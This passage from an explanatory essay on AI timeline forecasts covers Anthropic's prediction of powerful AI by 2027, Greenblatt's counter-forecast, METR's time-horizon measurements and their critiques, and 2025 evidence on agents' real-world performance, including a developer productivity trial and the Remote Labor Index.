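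Anthropic's confidence is hard to determine because its wording varied. In the announcement, Anthropic attributed the expectation to Amodei's essay, but he had written there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also stated without qualification that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought it fair to read Anthropic's position as a probability of about 50% by early 2027.

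To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt listed three things powerful AI should be able to do. The first is to carry out all, or virtually all, AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people do it now. The second is to do the same for the remote scientific work of almost any single company in most relevant fields. The third is to do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if AI obviously cannot do any of this by the start of July 2027. He considered AI research the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies.

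Anthropic had published no forecasts for the months in between, so Greenblatt built a timeline for it from *AI 2027*. A team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published this scenario in April 2025. In it, AI agents increasingly speed up AI research. They make research about 1.25 times as fast by October 2025 and become superhuman coders around March 2027. About six months later, AI reaches roughly the level that Anthropic calls powerful.

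Greenblatt thought the real speed-up in October 2025 was about 1.1 or less, and that AI was then roughly where the scenario had placed it in June. The scenario takes 27 months to get from there to powerful AI. For Anthropic to be right, the same progress had to fit into the 17 months between October 2025 and March 2027, about 63% of the time the scenario allows.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Length of engineering task that agents usually complete |
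|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |

On this timeline, agents do virtually all research engineering by December 2026 and all AI research by February 2027, and powerful AI arrives in March 2027. Task lengths are the time a skilled engineer at the company would need without special knowledge of the task.

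Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than this. His forecast for December 2026 resembles the row for March 2026, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast and agents completing tasks nearly a day long. He relied mainly on METR's measurements, which showed exponential growth in the length of task that models complete half the time. If that trend continued, the length would reach 16 hours on METR's tasks by the end of 2026. He guessed that agents could manage only about half that, or one eight-hour working day, on an AI company's own work.

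He put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. He argued that AI's ability to speed up its own development would have only a weak effect on the trend until late in the process, because research also depends on things other than engineering. Even engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. He thought breakthroughs in method large enough to break the trend happened about once a decade.

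Greenblatt had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend altogether. They argued that models had gone from barely working as software agents to being fairly good in only a year and a half, that models would likely reach the top score on every concrete test within a year or two, and that the companies had not yet tried hard to train them for long tasks. Greenblatt accepted that the trend was short and that the people who found it might have chosen it because it looked regular. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

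Even complete automation of engineering by then would not have convinced him that powerful AI was only months away. He expected full automation to require many skills that agents rarely need, and thought that closing the remaining gap might take one to four years. If agents were finishing multi-week tasks by June 2026 and engineers were three times as fast, he planned to raise his estimate from 6% to only about 15%. He made these estimates before the change that Karpathy dated to December 2025, so they do not reflect how the agents of 2026 performed.

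### Forecasts by people with products to sell

Altman, Weil and Amodei were executives at companies that were raising money and selling agents, so each had an interest in making agents sound close. The stronger wording in Anthropic's announcement fits the suspicion that this interest influenced what they said. So does Greenblatt's remark that he knew of nobody else at Anthropic who expected powerful AI as early as Amodei and Jack Clark, another of the company's leaders. But he added that many employees expected it only somewhat later.

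There is also evidence that the executives meant what they said. In September 2025, when the deadline was close enough to make a failure embarrassing, Clark confirmed that Anthropic still held something like the forecast view. Douglas thought an AI able to replace a white-collar worker was very likely by 2027, which is a similar date but for a much less capable system.

Douglas and Bricken also worked for a company that sold coding agents, but some of what they told Patel did not help its sales. They said that agents would probably get people's taxes wrong, that computer use was behind schedule, and that Douglas's earlier explanation had been mistaken. These admissions make their forecasts better evidence of sincere belief than a company announcement. But Patel had chosen guests who worked on the methods that were succeeding, and researchers with lower expectations had less reason to announce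 a date. The interviews therefore provide little evidence of how many of the guests' colleagues agreed with them.

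## March 2025: a measure of how long a task AI can complete

In May 2025 Douglas and Bricken described future agents by the length of the work they would do, such as a couple of hours or a junior engineer's day. METR had already published systematic measurements of this kind in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which it released on 19 March 2025 and later extended to newer models. The paper proposes measuring a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

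Ordinary benchmarks show progress over many years poorly, because models soon reach the top score. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to astronomy. GPT-3 scored 44% on it in 2020, and GPT-4 had scored 86% by 2023. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so the remaining differences mean little. Researchers can write a harder exam, but its scores don't show how much harder it is. METR avoided this problem by timing people on every task it could, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale.

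### Timing the tasks

METR combined three sets of tasks, 170 in all. A program scores every one of them.

| Task set | Number of tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Work out from examples how to convert data files, and write a script that does it (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Train the small GPT-2 model to be an effective chatbot |

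METR wrote the SWAA tasks for this study because GPT-3 solved none of the longer tasks and GPT-2 could not run in the harness. The writers did not see any model's answers until they had finished.

For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing successfully and quickly. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks with an application accurate enough to time two-second answers. Altogether, people spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts.

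A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it successfully. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that lacked usable timings.

METR ignored people's failed attempts, which made up almost half of those on the longer tasks. It judged that many people had failed for reasons irrelevant to a model, such as being bored or earning more by moving on to another task. But ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, since a person who gave up after six hours doesn't count. When METR applied its formula to the contractors, it got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although it had paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

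### From test runs to a time horizon

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Most models used the same simple harness, which let them run Python code and terminal commands. METR counted each run as a success or a failure. On the RE-Bench tasks, a run succeeded if it matched the average score people reached in about eight hours.

METR describes how each model's success rate declines on longer tasks with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

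p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, and t is how long the task takes a human. METR fits h and β to the model's results. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives each task in a group of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n to keep such groups from dominating the result.

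The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, shows how this works. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gave its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes. METR's figure for its 80% horizon on the same tasks was 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^β must equal 4. That gives β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.58. With this slope, doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by 1.5. The same curve gives a length for any other success rate:

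| Chance of success | Odds | Task length on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | About 7 minutes |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | About 7 seconds |

The last three rows are calculated and go beyond what METR has measured well. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could succeed 99% of the time, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

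Even the first two rows are uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The 80% horizon is not measured independently of the 50% horizon, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. If a model begins to solve some very long tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon can fall even if it does short tasks as well as before.

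In a later note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also expects errors in the task lengths to make 80% horizons too low in general, and the 50% horizons of the most capable models too high. It estimates, with great uncertainty, that correcting for these errors could lower those 50% horizons by about 30%. The 80% horizon also depends on the shape of the curve. If the risk of failure per minute were constant, as Ord at first assumed, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times METR's figure.

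### The trend from 2019 to 2025

The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR estimates the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The trend forms a straight line on a graph where each step up the vertical axis multiplies the task length by the same amount. Beth Barnes, METR's co-founder, said in a New York Times article that the researchers had not expected such a clear trend or such a straight line.

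The horizons below come from METR's paper, with three exceptions. Lee gives the rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
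| GPT-4, newer version | November 2023 | 9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, newer version | October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |

On this measure, capability had not plateaued for long. The flattest stretch ran from November 2023 to May 2024, when the best horizon stayed near nine minutes. Patel told Schulman at the end of that stretch that no model since GPT-4 seemed significantly better, and he may have noticed something real. But six months is too short to show that progress had stalled, given that METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction. The horizon had doubled again by June 2024.

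METR cites a sample of failed runs as part of its evidence that newer models adapt better to mistakes. In 12 of 31 runs, the newer version of GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. These loops, which had ended many runs in 2023, had become rare. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task early or submitting an answer without checking it, though the tasks o1 failed were harder than those GPT-4 failed.

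The horizons also help explain why agents seemed useless even as they improved. According to METR, a ten-minute task can be the easiest meaningful step of a real software project, such as configuring a common package. The shortest tasks worth paying for on their own take about an hour. The 80% horizons in the paper are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of around ten minutes. A programmer would save little time by delegating such a task, because explaining it and checking the result may take just as long.

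The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days, but was four to six times shorter. At one doubling every seven months, it reaches any given length 14 to 18 months after the 50% horizon does. A user who needs tasks to succeed 80% of the time would therefore find agents useful more than a year later than the 50% horizon implies.

Reliability may have progressed less steadily in 2025. Applying the paper's ratio gives o3 an 80% horizon of between 18 and 28 minutes in April 2025. Seven months later, Opus 4.5's was 27 minutes. The 80% horizon may hardly have risen while the 50% horizon more than doubled. This could reflect a plateau in reliability, a flatter fitted curve, or errors in the task lengths. METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

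The measurements of 2025 also depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data contained only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the best models had reached that year. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train on similar tasks, even by accident, and raise its models' horizon. A reader of the post agreed that individual measurements are noisy and easy to influence, but argued that the six-year trend and similar trends in other data are much harder to dismiss.

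METR forecast that if the same trend continued, agents would reach a 50% horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Progress since 2024 seemed faster, and at that pace the date could be as early as 2027, though that estimate relied on only seven models. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares several growth curves fitted to METR's data. Those that keep rising reach one month between November 2027 and September 2028 on average, but one that levels off almost never reaches it. The straight line up to 2025 therefore gives little indication of when progress might slow.

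### Other kinds of work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were among the first to object. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), they praised the tasks but called the vertical axis arbitrary, because the time a person needs for the same kind of task can vary widely. Counting words takes longer in a longer passage, and Leonard Cohen spent years on a song while Bob Dylan wrote some in an afternoon. They argued that one could assemble two reasonable collections of simple tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and that GPT-4 would get half of each right.

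This is a good objection to treating a horizon as a general measure of what AI can do, and METR accepts that a horizon applies only to a particular collection of tasks. The objection is weaker against the trend. METR tested the models on the same collection, so using different tasks would undermine the trend only if it changed how fast the horizons grew as well as how long they were.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a larger set of 228 METR tasks to test the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and found that the assumption holds over most of the range, but that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30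 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they plotted the models' estimated ability directly, it still rose steadily, and the result almost matched METR's original estimates.

Marcus and Davis also complained that METR had studied only software tasks, and that posts on social media treated the results as if they applied to all thinking. METR replied in July 2025 with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which applied the method to other benchmarks. METR found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

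A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is five to seven doublings behind, so at one doubling every seven months, computer use would trail programming by three to four years. Coding agents could therefore have become useful while agents that book hotels still failed, even if both improved steadily. But the measure does not work for every kind of task. METR notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. METR could not explain this, since price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

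### Clean tasks and automatic scores

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear goals and involve no other people or agents. The environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake seldom ruins the result. METR adds that tasks with automatic scoring can be used to train models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Models may therefore be unusually good at the kind of task that is easiest to measure.

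METR checked its longer tasks for 16 features of messy work, such as a changing environment or irreversible mistakes. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of under an hour, the success rate rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

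Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the results on the messier half of the tasks should have been the headline. In the graph he cites, no model succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks. METR's reply concerns how success grew over time. A similar rise on messy tasks is evidence against a plateau, but the low success rate helps to explain why agents disappointed people who gave them real work.

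None of METR's tasks was very messy, however. As Second Thoughts points out, they averaged 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. So METR could not show that agents were improving at the same pace on the messiest work.

### People new to the code

METR's contractors had never seen the code they worked on, but a company would normally give such a task to someone who knew the code well. When METR compared the two groups on a few real problems from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. For example, one repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

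The agents' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. The agents often knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the code. A maintainer took less than five minutes to add simple comments to ten files, but the three models METR tried almost always failed at this task.

Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that an experienced insider might sometimes need only a tenth of the contractors' time. METR answers that its horizons describe what a new employee or freelancer could do. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

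If every task were ten times shorter than METR thought, each horizon would be ten times shorter, but the doubling time would stay the same. Agents would reach any given horizon just under two years later. Witkin replies that the error is unlikely to be the same for every task. He argues that expertise probably saves more time on long tasks than on short ones, so the long tasks may be much shorter than METR believes and the true trend may be less steep. He also objects that METR recruited few people for each task, mostly through its own network, and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but Witkin thinks they were too uncertain to outweigh the hourly rate.

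If METR's times were right for tasks of a few seconds but ten times too long for tasks of two hours, the horizon would have grown from 2 seconds to roughly 11 minutes between GPT-2 and o3, doubling about every nine months. Growth would be slower than METR estimated, but it still wouldn't have plateaued over the six years.

Uneven errors could distort short-term trends more than long-term ones. METR reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, a colleague, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR's estimates of how long those tasks take people are consistently too high or too low, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. The data are therefore better suited to showing a six-year trend than what happened in a particular half-year.

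Witkin is also concerned that about a third of the HCAST tasks have published solutions, which models may have memorised. METR later compared results with and without the tasks it had made public, about 15% of a newer set, and found similar 50% horizons for all but one model. This suggests that including the public tasks did not inflate most models' results, but it does not rule out memorised solutions to the other tasks.

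### What 50% success means

Marcus and Davis also objected to combining task length with a 50% success rate, and Marcus repeated the objection in May 2026. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that reliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it. METR chose 50% because it can measure the middle of the curve most precisely. It also reports the 80% horizon and expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, but it has no measurements that could confirm this.

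An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR's example is GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. According to Wiblin, METR uses these thirds as a rule of thumb. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across all the models in their data. When a model attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if each attempt had been an independent draw at the success rate that a METR-style curve predicts.

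Retrying helps with tasks the AI sometimes completes, if somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. It doesn't help with the third of tasks that the AI always fails, so Wiblin thinks a company could not remove people from the work entirely at this success rate.

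## 2025: agents disappoint in use, and forecasters lengthen their timelines

METR's time horizons kept rising in 2025, but many people who gave agents real work were disappointed. In the second half of the year, many forecasters also pushed back their predicted dates for advanced AI. Those who explained their revisions in most detail mainly gave reasons other than disappointment with agents.

### Agents as products

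OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, and the broader ChatGPT Agent in July. Newport describes a run in which ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes trying to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Agents had got stuck in similar ways in 2023. One run doesn't show how often this happened, but it fits METR's finding that time horizons were far shorter for computer use than for software tasks.

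In March 2025 the Chinese app Manus caused a surge of excitement as the supposed first fully autonomous general agent. Users soon found it unreliable, as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*. That month the research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 customers of AI agents, and nearly half named reliability as a problem. One customer received partly processed information and made-up answers. Others struggled to connect the agents to their existing software, or worried about giving them access to sensitive data. The survey was small and did not measure how often agents failed, but the complaints fit both explanations Douglas and Bricken discussed in May: errors at each step and missing context.

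Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, blamed compounding errors. He said that if a model has a 1% error rate and plans over 5,000 steps, the chance that its answer is right becomes "random". If errors are independent, the chance of completing all 5,000 steps without one is far worse than that, at less than one in a billion billion (0.99^5000). Real agents can repair some of their errors, so the example exaggerates the problem.

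### A trial with experienced programmers

Programming was the field where agents worked best, yet METR found that AI tools slowed one group of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

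Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. If so, the developer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported how long each took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

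The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so using AI could not inflate the results by changing what counted as a task. Earlier studies of programmers at work had counted lines of code or submitted changes. AI can raise both without saving time, since a programmer may write longer code or divide the same work into smaller changes.

The trial measured the relative change in completion time:

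S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

A negative value means AI saved time. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict the result.

| Estimate | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
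| Measured result | +19% |

The measured result includes a correction for task difficulty. Without it, tasks done with AI took 34% longer, but those tasks also happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. But they were wrong about the effect of AI, even after using it for months. Programmers' reports that AI has made them faster are therefore weak evidence, as are the reports from late 2025 that agents had begun to work.

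Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI allowed, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output, and somewhat more with no activity on the screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

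Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew the code well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked knowledge that experienced contributors had never written down. They call this part of the analysis speculative because the trial was too small to test each cause separately.

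Inexperience with the tools does not seem to explain the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Selection bias is harder to rule out, because developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less willing to join a study that would take it away for half of their tasks.

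In a post about how it communicates its research, METR (2025) said its staff had considered whether to call the result a slowdown at all, or only to emphasise the gap between expectations and AI's actual effect. The paper reports the slowdown and emphasises the gap, but adds that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. A follow-up with the tools of late 2025 found a likely speed-up, though selection effects obscure its size (METR 2026).

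The slowdown is consistent with METR's time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes, but METR measures a task by how long it takes people new to the code, who had taken 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. A task that took one of the developers in the study two hours might therefore count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale, much longer than the tasks the model could usually complete.

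Becker and colleagues had early evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a code change correctly, but left out documentation or important tests and broke the project's style rules. Such a change saves time only if finishing it takes less time than writing it from scratch. If agents' work steadily needed less repair, a slowdown could therefore become a speed-up without any jump in capability.

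### Freelance projects

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents on a much wider range of work. It contains 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, including animated videos, building plans, product designs, games and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, the necessary files and the work the professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

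Three people compared each agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The benchmark's main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that passed.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
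| ChatGPT Agent | 1.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |

Only a few projects separate the best agent from the worst, so the ranking means little. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, and two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would agree just as often. The researchers also rechecked every result the evaluators had marked as a success, which is a more useful safeguard.

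The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' results, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when this meant looking at a design or playing a game. Unlike broken code, a badly drawn house produces no error message. The agents succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

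The benchmark leaves out some of the work that agents did best. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming, which covers the parts of a website or app that users do not see, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web-based platform. They also excluded teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, which would probably have been harder for agents. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The agents failed even with complete instructions, which makes their low scores stronger evidence of their limits.

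Almost all of the agents' work fell short of the standard, so the automation rate could hardly show improvement below it. When evaluators compared two agents' results directly, newer models generally did better than older ones. Still, a client in October 2025 would have had almost no reason to hire an agent for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a best automation rate of 15.8%, though with stronger harnesses and larger budgets.

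### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) considers it clearly wrong to say that GPT-5 was a massive failure and showed that AI progress had more or less stopped. He thinks this story circulates mainly among journalists and academics.

METR's figures support him on software. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February, it would have reached about 85 minutes by August. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April, the same calculation gives about 160 minutes. GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes was between the two, so it was roughly on trend.

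The name GPT-5 may have made this ordinary progress look like failure. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and GPT-5's was more than 30 times as long, after five doublings in 29 months. But OpenAI had released several better models in between, so someone who had been using o3 saw only the last and smallest part of that improvement. GPT-5 also completed only four of the 240 freelance projects, and people who mainly wanted help outside programming could reasonably have concluded that little had changed.

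### Reasoning outside mathematics and code

The arguments for longer timelines in 2025 were mostly about whether progress could continue at the same pace. One concerned the reasoning models, which laboratories had trained mainly on mathematics and code, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. According to Wiblin, many people in the industry hoped this training would also make the models better at messy tasks. This hope had some basis, because models trained to follow instructions had learned to follow them on almost every subject.

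This happened much less with reasoning. The new models were much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that he had lengthened his timeline for this reason. He had thought such a transfer of skills was one plausible route to very rapid progress, but he now thought the evidence had basically ruled it out.

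The best reply is that companies can train agents on messy tasks directly. By January 2026 many people thought Anthropic's newest model and agents were beginning to work with less supervision. Wiblin argues that if they were right, it was because Anthropic had trained specifically for this kind of work. Douglas and Bricken had predicted in May 2025 that companies would train agents for one job after another. The failure of skills to transfer is therefore a good argument against a sudden leap in every field, but a weaker one against steady progress. METR had also found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software.

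### The cost of training and thinking

Ord made the most detailed case that the gains from reasoning models would soon slow. Reinforcement learning taught the models to reason better and to make use of a much longer chain of thought. Wiblin, who relies on Ord's analysis, attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement to the longer chain of thought. Longer thinking is expensive because the company pays for it every time somebody uses the model. A company might be able to go from no thinking time to one minute, but Wiblin says there aren't enough chips in the world to give models 10 or 100 minutes in normal use.

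More training would be a one-off cost, but Ord found that it yields little. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published results that a company needs about 10,000 times as much computing power for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking.

Ord then compared this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computing power for pre-training as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that a model would need about 1,000 (10^3) times as much thinking to match the gain from one such step. Reinforcement learning has to grow by twice as many factors of ten, so it would need to increase 10^6, or a million, times, according to the forum version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Companies had made large gains in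 2024 and 2025 only because they had started from very little reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is inefficient because the model learns little from each attempt. It may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. In pre-training, every word of the text provides a correction. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pre-training does. Longer tasks make this worse, because the model has to do more work before it finds out whether it succeeded.

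Wiblin applies the same reasoning to METR's graph. Part of the growth in time horizons came from letting models think for longer, and in some cases running an agent may cost hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a software engineer. If horizons grow only because spending grows just as fast, the trend will end when agents cost more than the people they replace.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a longer task costs more whoever does it. Suppose one agent spends $5 on a task that would cost $100 in human wages, and its successor spends $50 on a task that would cost $1,000. The second agent uses ten times as much computing power, but each costs 5% of the human wages. On this view, higher spending should count as buying better results through longer thinking only when it rises as a share of human wages. That share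 is the right measure for deciding whether an agent is worth using, and growth in total spending alone does not show that agents are becoming too expensive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on how well reinforcement learning scales. Ord had to work from a handful of published graphs because the companies keep most of their numbers secret, and his figure of a millionfold increase combines several uncertain estimates. His argument that companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they did when they were starting from very little is more certain than his exact figures.

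Even that wouldn't prove that overall progress must slow, and Wiblin admits that he isn't confident in his own argument. AI companies had scaled up pre-training until the returns diminished, then training on human feedback, then reasoning. Each method became less productive, but the companies kept finding another. He sees no way to know in advance whether they will find the next one.

### Learning on the job

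Dwarkesh Patel expected a delay for a different reason. According to Wiblin, Patel observed that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predicted. He thought models lacked continual learning, the ability to gain knowledge and skills through experience after training ends.

A new employee may be of little use in the first week but much better after six months, once they have learned what the company wants and which mistakes to avoid. An AI model can read notes about earlier work, but its underlying skills stay the same until it is retrained. Better scores on self-contained tasks may therefore be a poor guide to its value in a job, where much of the necessary knowledge is not written down. The developers in METR's trial similarly complained that AI didn't use the unwritten knowledge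 behind their projects. Wiblin adds that there was little visible progress on continual learning in 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, took this objection more seriously than most. He thought the two most plausible limits of current methods were continual learning and the large amount of data that models need. But in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he doubted that AI would need to learn as people do to automate AI research. A company could instead give agents very large collections of notes, regularly update the model with what all its copies had learned, and quickly build new training tasks for whatever they did badly. He also thought human-level continual learning might be only a few years away.

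These substitutes seem most likely to work inside an AI company, which has the staff and computing power to retrain its own models. They would help less in an ordinary office, where the agent has to learn one customer's habits. Patel's objection therefore better explains why agents disappointed their users than why AI research would progress slowly.

Andrej Karpathy thought working agents were still about a decade away. In October 2025 he told Patel there had been "overpredictions going on in the industry", and said this would be the decade of the agent, not the year. Newport thinks Karpathy was implicitly agreeing with Marcus, who believes language models can never do what the companies promised.

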